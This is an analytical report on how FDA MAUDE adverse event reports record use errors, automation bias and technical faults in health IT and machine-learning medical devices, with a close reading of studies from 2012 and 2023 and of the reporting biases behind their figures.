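# Use errors and clinician reliance in FDA adverse event reports on health IT and machine-learning devices

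## What does an FDA device report contain, and what is automation bias?

MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public database of reports about medical devices that malfunctioned or may have harmed someone. It covers everything the law defines as a device, from hip implants to programs that analyze mammograms. Some of the programs it covers are machine-learning devices, which the FDA has authorized and which have at least one function learned from data. Others belong to health IT, the broader category of systems that store, move or display clinical information or support clinical decisions.

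Automation bias is the mistake of giving the output of such software more weight than it deserves, and so missing or discounting evidence that points the other way. MAUDE may contain examples, because someone may have to file a report when a doctor follows a program's wrong answer and a patient is harmed. How much that report could reveal about the doctor's reasoning depends on who writes it, why they have to write it, and what questions the form includes.

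### Who reports, and when

The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. One event can produce several reports. Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), requires manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" to report. User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes, ambulatory surgical facilities, and outpatient diagnostic and treatment facilities, but not physicians' offices, so a family doctor who uses a diagnostic program in an ordinary practice has no duty to report. Distributors must keep records of incidents but need not submit them.

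Health professionals, patients, caregivers and consumers may report voluntarily, and the FDA expressly invites them to report use errors as well as injuries. For everyone with a duty, the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these terms:

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
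| Manufacturer | Events that call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
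| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

Research papers sometimes reduce these reporting rules to a single 30-day deadline for everybody, which leaves out how a hospital's account reaches the FDA. A hospital that learns of a serious injury normally reports it to the manufacturer, which then includes the hospital's information in its own report to the FDA. Hospitals can report malfunctions voluntarily but don't have to. Much of the information in MAUDE about events on a ward has therefore passed through the device's manufacturer.

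The Code of Federal Regulations defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or requires medical or surgical intervention to prevent permanent damage. It defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, which include every claim in the device's labeling, or to otherwise perform as intended. This definition is easier to apply to a cracked casing than to a diagnostic program. If the labeling states that the program misses some cancers, one missed cancer is arguably not a malfunction.

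A facility or company must file a report when any information, including a professional's opinion, "reasonably suggests" that a device may have been a factor in an injury. Filing is not an admission of fault. No report is required if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device played no part in the injury. The facility or company then keeps the reasoning in its own files.

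User error alone does not exempt an event from reporting, because the regulation lists it among the ways a device can cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a non-binding guidance document, describes user error as "a device-related error or mistake made by the person using the device". The agency wants these errors reported because they often reflect problems with labeling, the user interface or other parts of the design. But a manufacturer need not report an event if it decides that user error was the sole cause, with no other performance issue and no death or serious injury. The record of a clinician's harmless mistake can therefore stay in the company's complaint files. None of these duties apply to software outside the legal definition of a device.

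### The parts of a report

Mandatory reports use Form FDA 3500A or its electronic equivalent. In the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of the regulations, *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the required contents. These include details of the patient, the device, and the person who first reported the event, including that person's occupation and whether they are a health professional. One field records whether the device's operator was a health professional, a lay user or patient, or someone else.

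Researchers who study causes mostly work from five parts of the report:

- The event type, which sorts the report as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else.
- The reporter, who may be a manufacturer, a facility, an importer or a volunteer.
- The problem codes, which are standard terms for what went wrong.
- The event narrative, a free-text description of how the device was involved, the nature of the problem, the patient's follow-up or treatment, and any surrounding conditions that may have mattered.
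- The manufacturer's narrative, where the company can add its own account alongside the results of any evaluation.

The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires manufacturers to investigate each event and evaluate its cause, which gives their accounts particular weight. They must also seek information missing from a hospital's report, explain what they could not get, and file a supplement if they obtain it later. MAUDE can therefore contain an early account of an event and a later one that contradicts it.

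Each of these fields is less reliable than its label suggests. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices with AI or machine-learning functions. Manufacturers and others had marked 91% of the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths. According to the narratives, the device was not involved in either death; in both cases, a relative had phoned the maker of a blood glucose meter to report that the user had died. Counting event types without reading the narratives would wrongly attribute both deaths to AI devices.

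The same team found that 73% of the reports lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. None of the reports gave the location of the event. The form itself may partly explain the missing locations. The eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* includes the location of the event, but the corresponding list for manufacturers does not. Researchers can't easily call the facility to find out, because the FDA generally may not disclose which facility made a report.

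The FDA warns that nobody can determine from the reports alone how often an event happens or what caused it. Events go unreported, reports contain inaccuracies, no one has verified that the device was responsible, and there is no count of how often people use each device.

### What the problem codes can express

Codes let an analyst search millions of reports without reading them, so a code for misplaced trust would be very useful. The FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* lists seven families of codes, which cover the device problem, the component involved, the patient's signs and symptoms, the impact on the patient's health, the type of investigation, its findings, and its conclusion about the root cause. Under the FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*, manufacturers choose at least one code from each family. Hospitals and importers use only the four families that describe the device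 and the patient, so they don't code the cause.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body of national regulators, maintains a shared vocabulary of codes, and each FDA code corresponds to one of them. In its coding guide, IMDRF (2026) tells reporters that a device problem code should give a factual, not speculative, answer to the question "what was the observed problem with the medical device?" For example, a reporter should not code a pump's alarm as a problem if it sounds because the tank is empty, since the alarm is working as intended. The root cause belongs in the conclusion code, which the manufacturer picks after its investigation.

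The terms are arranged in a hierarchy, and reporters should choose the narrowest one that fits. Some terms suit an algorithm that gives a wrong answer, such as "False Positive Result", which falls under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings".

Counts from openFDA, the agency's public data service, give an idea of which terms people actually use. These are for reports that the FDA received from 7 June to 5 October 2026:

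| Device problem term | Count |
|---|---|
| Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings | 250,506 |
| Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem | 71,178 |
| Insufficient Device Problem Information | 17,327 |
| Computer Software Problem | 10,231 |
| Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings | 9,528 |
| Improper or Incorrect Procedure or Method | 7,248 |
| Use of Device Problem | 6,778 |

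The figures cover devices of every kind and do not separate out those that use machine learning. The second most common term overall, with 162,212 uses, is "Failure to Osseointegrate", which describes an implant that has not bonded with bone. A wrong number from a glucose meter and a wrong finding from an image-reading program can both be coded under the term in the top line. A report can carry several codes, so the sum of the counts is not the number of reports.

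The specific terms for human mistakes describe something a person did to or with the machine, such as choosing the wrong settings or following the wrong procedure. Reporters can use "Use of Device Problem" for other trouble. A doctor who believes a wrong reading may have operated the machine correctly, so the specific terms may not fit. openFDA lists only the hundred most common terms here, and none of them names reliance on an output. A term for reliance could exist outside that list, but reporters would have to use it less often than "False Alarm", the rarest of the hundred, with 2,229 uses.

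Researchers who want to separate human from technical causes have mostly read the narratives and applied their own coding schemes. Looking for automation bias in those narratives requires a clear definition of what counts as automation bias.

### Reliance, use error and automation bias

Reliance means acting on a device's output, whether the output is right or wrong and whether or not trusting it is sensible. A doctor who treats a patient based on a correct laboratory result is relying on the analyzer, and medicine requires this kind of reliance.

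A use error is an action or omission by a user that produces a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. Many use errors involve no reliance on a device's output. A technician who enters the wrong patient weight into a dosing program, for example, makes a use error before the program has produced any output. A nurse who dismisses a correct warning also makes a use error, but one closer to the opposite of automation bias.

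Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong output. For example, an electrocardiogram machine in an emergency department might print "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes, when the tracing on the same sheet clearly shows a regular rhythm, with the small wave that normally comes before each beat. A physician who reads the printed line but doesn't look at the tracing might then prescribe a blood thinner.

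In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose a ward uses a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One night, a patient's chart shows a rising temperature and falling blood pressure, but the program gives no warning. The nurse therefore assumes the patient is fine and does not call a doctor until morning.

For an event to count here as automation bias, a report has to support three things:

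1. The output was wrong. A missing warning counts as wrong output if the system should have given one.
2. Contrary evidence was available to the user.
3. The user followed the output without weighing that evidence.

Small changes to the electrocardiogram case show why each condition is necessary. If the printed diagnosis had been correct, the physician's habit of skipping the tracing would be just as bad, but no harm would follow and nobody would have a reason to file a report. If the tracing had failed to print, the physician would have relied on a wrong output with nothing at hand to contradict it. If the physician had studied the tracing, found it ambiguous and accepted the printed diagnosis, the judgment may have been poor, but the physician would have weighed the evidence.

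The test is deliberately strict. It will exclude some real cases because reporters may not know, or may not write down, what the user considered. A looser test that counted any harm after a wrong output would be worse, because it would treat every inaccurate device as proof of careless clinicians.

If the patient on the blood thinner has a serious bleed, the hospital has ten work days to tell the manufacturer. Whoever codes the report might reasonably choose "False Positive Result" for the device and, for the patient, "Misdiagnosis / Misclassification", a health-impact term in IMDRF's *Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting (AER)* (2020). Both codes would be accurate, but they would also fit the case of the physician who never had a tracing to look at. Only the narrative could distinguish the two cases, and only if somebody recorded that the tracing was there and that the physician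 had not read it. If instead a cardiologist stops the drug after a week and the patient is fine, the hospital does not have to report anything. The manufacturer has to report only if it regards the misprinted diagnosis as a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

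## How did studies of health IT reports separate use problems from technical ones?

The first studies to search MAUDE narratives for the causes of health IT problems used reports from before 2011, so their results describe an earlier generation of hospital software.

*Review of Reported Clinical Information System Adverse Events*, accepted for publication in February 2011, covered three databases of device reports. Among more than 1.4 million reports, it found only 120 unique ones about clinical information systems. Some described missing or incorrect data, and others described data displayed for the wrong patient. The paper connected these events with the design, implementation, use and support of the systems.

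Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012), in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety problems*, counted human and technical problems separately. Other researchers later adapted their classification to machine-learning devices, so newer results share its strengths and gaps.

### The 2012 search

Magrabi and colleagues searched 899,768 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to July 2010 and retrieved 1,100 about health IT. After removing duplicates and unrelated reports, they had 678 reports describing 436 events.

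The team began with an existing classification of 32 categories of health IT problem. They worked through a subset of the events several times, looking for problems it did not cover, and added four technical categories: software functionality, system configuration, interfaces with devices, and network configuration. Two coders then independently classified the remaining events, giving each event as many categories as it needed. The team measured how consistently they had coded the major categories and the consequences using kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance.

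The 436 events contained 712 problems. Magrabi and colleagues classed 96% of these as machine-related (device problems, in this report's terms) and 4%, or about 28, as occurring at the human-computer interface (use problems).

Patients were harmed in 46 events (11%), including four deaths that the team linked to health IT problems. Almost half of the events were hazardous circumstances, meaning that something could have led to harm or a near miss. For example, an ordering system may fail to show a patient's allergy. If someone reports the problem before any clinician has acted on the faulty screen, there is no human decision to classify.

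### How the scheme sorts a problem

A coder first decides whether a problem lies mainly with a person or with the machine, then whether it arose when information went into the system, moved between systems, or came out. Technical faults outside these stages, such as a crashed computer, go into a general group. Contributing factors, such as poor training, have their own group.

Mardon, Olinger and colleagues (2014), in *Health Information Technology Adverse Event Reporting*, a study for the US government's health IT office, listed the codes when they applied the expanded scheme to hospital reports. Arranged by stage, the main ones are:

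| Stage | Technical problems | Human problems |
|---|---|---|
| Information input | Data capture down or unavailable | Wrong input; missing data; failure to update data; failure to communicate or carry out a task |
| Information transfer | Network down or slow; faulty interface between systems | None |
| Information output | Output device down; record unavailable; output or display error | Wrong record retrieved; incomplete reading of the record; didn't look; not alerted; misread or misinterpreted |
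| General technical | Computer down or slow; software unavailable; login failure; data loss; the four categories added in 2012 | None |
| Contributing factors | None | Staffing or training; interruption; multitasking; failure to carry out a duty, such as logging off |

Automation bias would have to appear in the output row, because it begins with something the system displayed or failed to display. The human codes in that row cover people who looked at the wrong thing, looked at too little, or misunderstood what they saw, but not people who read a wrong result correctly and believed it.

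A surgical case shows the difficulty of separating use problems from technical ones. *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT* (Magrabi, Ong and Coiera, 2016), which drew on reports to MAUDE and similar systems, describes CT images with reversed orientation markers that led a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of a patient's head. The 2012 sample included 17 reports of flipped images, according to *Building Usability Knowledge for Health Information Technology* (2019), a reanalysis of some of the same reports.

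A coder would probably classify the reversed markers as a technical problem, specifically an output or display error. If the manufacturer had traced the reversal to a bug, the coder could add a software functionality problem. If a technologist had entered the patient's position incorrectly, the coder would apply "wrong input" and record a human problem as well. The event's consequences, which are coded separately, would count as harm.

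The surgeon's action is harder to classify. "Misread or misinterpreted" doesn't fit, because the surgeon correctly read markers that were wrong. "Didn't look" might fit if the narrative mentioned an earlier scan that the surgeon hadn't opened. Without such a detail, the coded data would contain only a display error and an injured patient, and a reader would have to infer that a surgeon had acted in between.

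Whether the case was automation bias would depend on whether the surgeon had evidence pointing to the other side. As with the misprinted electrocardiogram, the codes would be the same either way.

The scheme handles slips in operating the software much better. In one event in the 2012 study, a patient received an excessive dose, and the prescribing system had a drop-down menu with too many options in a counterintuitive order. If the prescriber picked the wrong line, "wrong input" describes the mistake well, and a second code can record any fault in the software. This would be a use error, but not one caused by relying on the software's output.

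The relevant code for omission errors is "not alerted". Magrabi and colleagues give the example of a clinician who prescribes the wrong medication, assuming that the system will warn of any drug interaction. The code can record only that no warning appeared, so it would not distinguish a clinician who was counting on an alert from one who never thought about alerts.

### What the 4% measures

The 4% is a share of the problems in a set of reports. It doesn't measure how often use errors occur because, as the FDA warns, some events go unreported and usage counts are missing. The percentage also depends on whether problems or events are counted. If each of the roughly 28 human-computer problems came from a different event, they would account for about 6% of the events.

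The share of use problems changes far more when different people write the reports. Mardon and colleagues worked with two patient safety organizations, which collect confidential reports from hospitals and other providers. Analysts at one, UHC, combined the 2012 scheme with codes from a federal reporting form and applied them to 1,559 health IT events. They counted 1,350 computer-related problems and 1,676 at the human-computer interface. The published rows for the second group add up to only 1,271, but even that total is nearly half of all the problems.

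Most of those human problems were clerical. Errors in entering or retrieving data accounted for 827, including 246 in which someone used the wrong patient's record. Staff overlooked information in 199 cases and did not review or look for it in another 138. In another 12 cases, a user ignored or overrode an alert.

ECRI, the other organization, classified 671 events and found 125 cases of wrong input, 157 of missing data, and only two output or display errors. Its analysts had selected reports containing the word "order" and either "record" or "document", which probably favored clerical mistakes over faulty displays. But Marella and other analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority found a similar pattern in a third collection of hospital reports. Most of the 3,099 reports they examined about electronic health records involved human data entry errors.

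Manufacturers supplied most of the MAUDE reports, and they can see a software fault more easily than what happened at the bedside. Hospital staff see the wrong entry but may never learn about a fault behind it. The gap between the two sources therefore doesn't show that staff at these hospitals were many times more careless than the people in the MAUDE reports. Mardon and colleagues also point out that staff who notice a human mistake may not suspect that health IT played a part, so some use problems may also be missing from the hospital figures.

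The MAUDE narratives contain more about users than the 4% suggests. For *Building Usability Knowledge for Health Information Technology*, human factors specialists re-examined 359 of the 678 reports, which an earlier analysis had identified as involving human factors. These reports covered 242 incidents, more than half of the 436 events. The article does not explain how the human factors label relates to the 4%, but the two clearly measure different things.

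The specialists looked for usability flaws, meaning system features that hinder proper use, and found them in 229 incidents. Imaging software accounted for 107 of these, and systems for ordering, records and medication for another 79. In 68 incidents, the narrative also described problems the user had.

The 2012 coding recorded about 28 human-computer problems, but the narratives described trouble for users in 68 incidents. Even allowing for rounding, the coding must have recorded only machine-related problems in at least three dozen of those incidents. Not all of the trouble was use error. The specialists sorted it into six broad groups: distrust of the system, errors, uncertainty, missed information, breaches of safety procedures, and extra work. Too much trust in the system has no group of its own.

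In 36 incidents, the specialists could trace every step from a flaw, through the user, to a patient safety problem without guessing. Thirty-one of these involved medication ordering, records or pharmacy software. In 26 of the 31, the flaw was that information was wrong, ambiguous, missing or hard to find. Clinicians then overlooked something or handled an order incorrectly, and some of the patients died.

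Those 26 incidents are the best place in the 2012 sample to look for automation bias, though many probably don't qualify. For example, a doctor who never receives a test result has not trusted the system too much. When the information was wrong, the chain shows that it affected a clinician's work, but not that the clinician had a reason to doubt it.

Better categories might recover some of what the 2012 coding lost, but Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems for Health Information Technology–Related Incidents*, doubts that they could recover all of it. Jabin argues that any classification splits an interaction between people and software into separate pieces, and that adding categories only changes what is lost. In one example, a single label for a duplicate medication order hides the combined effects of the software, the workflow, the staff and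 the organization.

Jabin also worries that "use error" becomes a routine label that puts responsibility on the user too easily. That may well happen in hospital reports, but the opposite seems more common in the 2012 MAUDE data, where the technical fault gets a code and the user's part is left out.

### Later searches of MAUDE

Much of the later work focused on how to find health IT reports. Magrabi and colleagues had searched by brand name, generic name and manufacturer, which reporters can misspell or mix up. In *Exploring Health Information Technology Events from FDA MAUDE Database*, Yao, Kang and colleagues (2018) examined an alternative, the three-letter product codes that the FDA assigns to types of device.

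The team filtered reports from 2008 to 2016 by keyword and took a sample, in which three experts identified 2,234 reports involving health IT. All three experts read the reports from 2011, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.82 to 0.87, which is high agreement. But this measured agreement on whether a report involved health IT, which is an easier question than whether the user or the machine was at fault.

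Some product codes were better guides than others to which reports the experts would accept. The experts accepted 662 of the 768 sampled reports under the code for patient monitors with alarms, but only 241 of 1,624 under the code for radiological image processing.

Yao and colleagues used the broader keyword list and a revised review method, and estimated that health IT accounted for 0.69% of MAUDE reports, compared with 0.1% in the 2012 study. Nearly 30% of the reports they accepted had the patient-monitor code, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as health IT, and the increase is not evidence that health IT became seven times more dangerous.

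*Evidence-based clinical engineering* (Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza, 2023) used 1,857 reports from January 2008 to June 2010 that experts had labeled as health IT. That is 2.7 times the 678 reports in the 2012 study, which covered almost the same period. If the additional reports contain a different mix of problems, a new analysis could produce a figure quite far from 4%.

Luschi and colleagues used the labeled reports to train a language model to identify other reports about health IT. They tested it on 741 reports, about half of which concerned health IT. The model identified all of the health IT reports and wrongly flagged about four of the rest. In the full set of reports from that period, however, only about one in 280 concerned health IT. At the same error rate, the model would wrongly flag more than 5,000 reports in that set, so people would still have to read the ones it flagged. The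 model also doesn't separate use problems from technical ones.

In *Toward safer health care*, Kang, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) developed a strategy for reviewing MAUDE. Among the factors contributing to the health IT events they identified, they frequently found hardware problems, software problems and poor user interface design. Human and technical causes are hardest to separate when the problem involves interface design. In the case of the overlong drop-down menu, one coder might blame the prescriber for choosing the wrong dose and another might blame the menu, though both had read the narrative correctly.

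## What did 266 reports on machine-learning devices show about use problems?

Farah Magrabi and colleagues built their 2012 classification around hospital software. In 2023, a team at Macquarie University in Australia applied an expanded version to machine-learning devices, in the first systematic study of MAUDE reports about them. David Lyell led the work with Magrabi, according to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. The study, summarized on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet as *More than algorithms* (2023), found that most of the reported problems lay outside the algorithms.

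The team also found that use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm to a patient. Any conclusion about clinicians from this finding depends on how the team found and coded the reports, and on which events are reported to the FDA.

### Finding the reports

MAUDE has no field for whether a device uses machine learning, so the team first needed a list of devices to search for. They compiled one from seven journal articles and an online database kept by the American College of Radiology. Together these sources had 875 entries covering 508 different devices.

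The team then looked for reports submitted between 1 January 2015 and 22 October 2021, in three ways:

1. They searched openFDA by approval number, though few reports included one.
2. They searched openFDA by manufacturer and device name, and kept incidents that happened after the device's approval.
3. They searched the MAUDE website by hand for devices meant for consumers, because some consumers named the manufacturer and not the device.

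Each openFDA search returned only the first 1,000 reports. Five devices had more than that, including one with 11,848, but the team excluded all five because it could not confirm that any of them used machine learning.

Most of the published lists did not explain how their compilers knew that a device used machine learning. For every device that turned up in a report, the team therefore read the FDA's approval documents and the manufacturer's marketing material. They kept the device only if one of these mentioned AI, machine learning or a specific method such as a neural network. This left 266 events involving 25 devices:

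| Type of device | Devices | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1 | 184 |
| Patient monitors | 2 | 28 |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | 4 | 16 |
| Radiotherapy planning | 3 | 13 |
| Ultrasound | 5 | 8 |
| CT | 3 | 6 |
| Drug dose calculators | 2 | 5 |
| Computer-assisted surgery | 2 | 2 |
| Simulation of blood flow in the heart's arteries | 1 | 2 |
| Computer-assisted detection | 1 | 1 |
| Fertility and contraception software | 1 | 1 |

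The check established that a device contained machine learning, but not that the learned part contributed to the event. A mammography machine whose arm moves without a command counts as a machine-learning device even if the fault is in a motor. Even when a device's output is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the learned part caused the error. In the product that simulates blood flow, machine learning only traces the arteries on a CT scan and a physics model then calculates the flow, so a wrong value could come from either step.

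The team also excluded devices that only supply data to a separate machine-learning program, most commonly blood glucose meters. Babic and colleagues included a DarioHealth glucose meter in their study of AI devices. It had 275 reports, more than the whole Macquarie sample. Reporters labeled 231 of them as malfunctions but often attributed the event to user error, such as using expired test strips. If the Macquarie team had included meters like this one, use problems could have made up a much larger share of their sample.

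### One category for each event

Unlike the 2012 coders, the Macquarie team gave each event exactly one category. They first decided whether the event was mainly a device problem or a use problem, then chose the category based on the root cause the reporter identified or the most important factor leading up to the event. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other facilities 11, and voluntary reporters 14, so the reporter's view of the cause was usually the manufacturer's.

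Two investigators independently coded every event and then agreed on a final answer. A third helped with disagreements and uncertain cases, and a clinician advised when needed. The article doesn't give a figure for how often the first two disagreed.

The team added three categories to the older scheme:

- **Contraindicated use** means using a device for something, or on someone, that its labeling rules out.
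- **Errors in task execution** are mistakes in carrying out a task with the device, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning a patient incorrectly.
- **Algorithm errors** are wrong or inaccurate results that arise when the device processes its input.

Contraindicated use can occur without a malfunction. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a device's intended performance as the use for which its maker labels or markets it, so a consumer ECG device labeled only for detecting irregular heart rhythms does not malfunction when it misses a heart attack.

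The results were:

| Main cause | Category | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | No data captured, for example because a scan stopped midway | 203 |
| Device problem | Faulty data captured, for example an image with parts cut off | 15 |
| Device problem | Algorithm error | 25 |
| Device problem | Other software fault inside the device | 3 |
| Device problem | Output unavailable because the software froze | 1 |
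| Use problem | Error in user input or task execution | 11 |
| Use problem | Contraindicated use | 7 |

The article reports 248 device problems (93%) and 18 use problems (7%), but the device rows add up to 247, so one event is missing from the published breakdown. The first two rows make up the 218 events (82%) in which the device had trouble acquiring data.

The one-category rule can hide automation bias. In the case of the misprinted ECG diagnosis, a coder who must choose a single main cause could reasonably choose the algorithm error. The event would then count as a device problem, and the results would not show the physician's part in it. Commission errors are therefore at least as likely to be among the 25 algorithm errors as among the 18 use problems.

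Clinicians accounted for at most 12 of the 18 use problems, because six of the seven contraindicated-use events involved consumers with the same type of ECG device. Most of those 12 were mistakes in settings, calibration, data entry or positioning, and they happened before the device had given the clinician any result to trust.

### How the team arrived at the fourfold figure

The team also classified each report by the most serious patient outcome it described. They found 175 hazards that could have led to harm in other circumstances (66%), 43 events with actual harm (16%), 11 near misses (4%) and five complaints (2%).

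According to the article's results section, 24 of the remaining 32 events (9% of the total) had no consequences and eight (3%) disrupted care, for example because staff had to reschedule scans. The abstract swaps the two percentages, but the results section is probably right, since it gives counts and examples.

Cross-tabulating harm with the main cause produces the study's best-known result:

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
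|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Device problems | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

The relative risk is the first percentage divided by the second. Ten out of 18 is 55.6% and 33 out of 248 is 13.3%, so the ratio is 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 7. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gave a probability below 0.001 of a difference this large if harm were unrelated to the type of problem.

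The arithmetic is correct, and the difference within these 266 events is large. In the Macquarie University announcement, Lyell described problems with how people used the devices as "more likely to lead to patient harm". That is true of the reports, but whether it is also true in hospitals depends on whether harmful and harmless events are equally likely to be in MAUDE.

### Why harmful use errors are easier to find in MAUDE

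Harmless malfunctions and harmless use errors do not have the same chance of being reported. Manufacturers must report many harmless malfunctions, but they are exempt from reporting harmless events that they blame entirely on the user.

The FDA's guidance for manufacturers illustrates the difference with two delayed operations in which the patient remains stable and suffers no ill effects. In one, the surgical team sets up a device of the wrong size and has to fetch the right one, and the delay is not reportable. In the other, a suture breaks, and the delay may be reportable as a malfunction.

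Two other parts of the guidance require manufacturers to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that a clinician catches before it hurts the patient if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm. Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA presumes it is likely to do so again. The manufacturer must then report further cases of the same malfunction, including harmless ones, normally until two years have passed without another death or serious injury. One death or serious injury can therefore lead to many reports in which nobody was hurt. The guidance contains no similar presumption for use errors.

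Invented numbers show how much this could matter. The example is reasoning about the reporting rules, not a finding of the study. Suppose that clinicians make 100 use errors with machine-learning devices, and ten of them harm a patient. All ten harmful errors get reported, but only eight of the 90 harmless ones do:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use errors that happen | 10 | 90 | 10% |
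| Use errors that someone reports | 10 | 8 | 56% |

The second row matches the study's figures for use problems exactly. Suppose that people report device problems equally often whether or not they cause harm, so that 13% of device problems are harmful both in practice and in the reports. Use errors would then be slightly less dangerous than device problems, but an analyst with only the reports would conclude that they were four times as dangerous.

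The odds of harm in the reports equal the odds in practice multiplied by a selection factor, which is the chance that a harmful event gets reported divided by the chance that a harmless one does. The odds in the reports are 10 to 8, or 1.25, for use problems and 33 to 215, or about 0.15, for device problems. To explain the whole difference, the selection factor would have to be about eight times as large for use problems as for device problems.

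If harm does not affect whether device problems are reported, the gap disappears when harmful use errors are eight times as likely to be reported as harmless ones. That seems plausible, since the rules require reports of harmful use errors but not of harmless ones. The factor is about 11 in the invented example, but nobody has measured the real factor.

Some harmless use problems are still reported, though, and they made up eight of the 18 use problems in the study. The glucose meter reports that Babic and colleagues describe are further evidence that companies sometimes file a user's mistake as a malfunction. The exemption also covers use errors that cause minor harm, so the rules favor reports of serious harm, not of everything the Macquarie team counted as harm. Harm probably makes device problems somewhat more likely to be reported too, in which case the factor for use errors would have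 to be higher than eight.

Evidence from outside the FDA's system is consistent with the Macquarie result. A dedicated safety team handled 850 events in England's national health IT program between 2005 and 2011, and problems involving human factors had about four times the odds of being linked to harm, though only 22 of the events harmed anyone. In *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, incidents caused by human factors also did more harm than technical ones, although the researchers urge caution because their sample was very small. Technical factors had seemed responsible for the harm until the incidents were investigated.

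These findings make it less likely that the FDA's rules alone produced the fourfold figure. But people could be similarly selective about what they report without any legal exemption. A nurse who enters the wrong weight and soon corrects it has little reason to tell anyone, whereas a system crash affects a whole ward, so somebody will call for help. Studies of voluntary reports may therefore share the bias, which makes agreement between them weaker support than it appears.

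The 56% and 13% are rates of harm among reports. They can be used to describe the sample, but not to estimate the chance that a use error or device fault will injure a patient.

### How much depends on one machine and a few cases?

The single mammography device also dominates the split between device and use problems. The study's list of harms includes one mammography case that was clearly a use problem, in which incorrectly entered data put biopsy markers in the wrong place. If that was the device's only use problem, removing the device leaves 82 events, of which 17 were use problems, and raises the share of use problems from 7% to 21%.

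The fourfold figure hardly changes when the 26 mammography device events in the list of harms are excluded. On the same assumption, nine of the remaining 17 use problems involved harm (53%), compared with eight of 65 device problems (12%), a ratio of 4.3. The mammography device therefore explains much of the impression that use problems are rare, but not the finding that they were more often harmful.

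The definition of harm affects the ratio more. In 23 of the 43 harmful events, the patient received extra X-rays, mostly because a scan failed and had to be repeated. All 23 appear to have been device problems. If extra X-rays didn't count as harm, only ten of the 248 device problems (4%) would be harmful, and the ratio would rise from 4.2 to almost 14.

Someone who relied on the FDA's event types would also miss many of these milder harms. Reporters filed 25 events as injuries, one as a death and two as "other". Even if all 28 involved harm, reporters must have filed at least 15 of the 43 harmful events as malfunctions.

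With only ten harmful use problems, a few coding decisions could also change the ratio noticeably. If the coders had blamed the device in three of those ten cases, the ratio would fall to 3.3. The confidence interval of 2.5 to 7 understates the true uncertainty because it doesn't account for such disagreements, or for the possibility that the 184 events from one model include the same fault many times.

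The study does not break down harm by type of use problem, but its list contains exactly ten use problems that involved harm. Eight were among the 11 input or task errors, and two were among the seven cases of contraindicated use. The high rate of harm thus comes mainly from radiotherapy plans, surgical navigation and similar work in which a wrong setting or position can injure a patient directly, and little of it comes from too much trust in an algorithm's answer.

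A follow-up study by the same group suggests that the general pattern continued for a few months. In *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Wang, Lyell and colleagues used 275 reports they had found by hand to train programs to recognize reports about machine-learning devices. They then tested the programs on 895,627 new reports submitted from November 2021 to March 2022.

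Three of the programs together flagged 52 events, and the team confirmed that 40 involved machine-learning devices. All three flagged the same 29 events, and 26 of those were again problems acquiring data from imaging systems. Two others were algorithm errors in which a consumer ECG device misidentified a heart rhythm.

A program trained on reports about imaging faults is likely to find more reports about imaging faults, so this is not independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues found that only the program that relied on the text of the reports identified any new devices. A fourth program, which combined the text with the device's type and brand name, did best in the initial tests but flagged 7,707 of the new reports, far too many to be useful.

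### Is 7% more than the 4% for health IT?

The 4% is a share of problems and the 7% is a share of events, so the difference between them does not show that use problems became more common as machine learning arrived. Counted by event, the 2012 share would be about 6% at most.

The categories also changed. The 2012 scheme had no category for contraindicated use, which accounts for seven of the 18 use problems in the newer study. Without those seven, the share is 11 of 266, or 4%. The 4% figure may be a coincidence, because coders using the older scheme might have put some of the seven into another human category.

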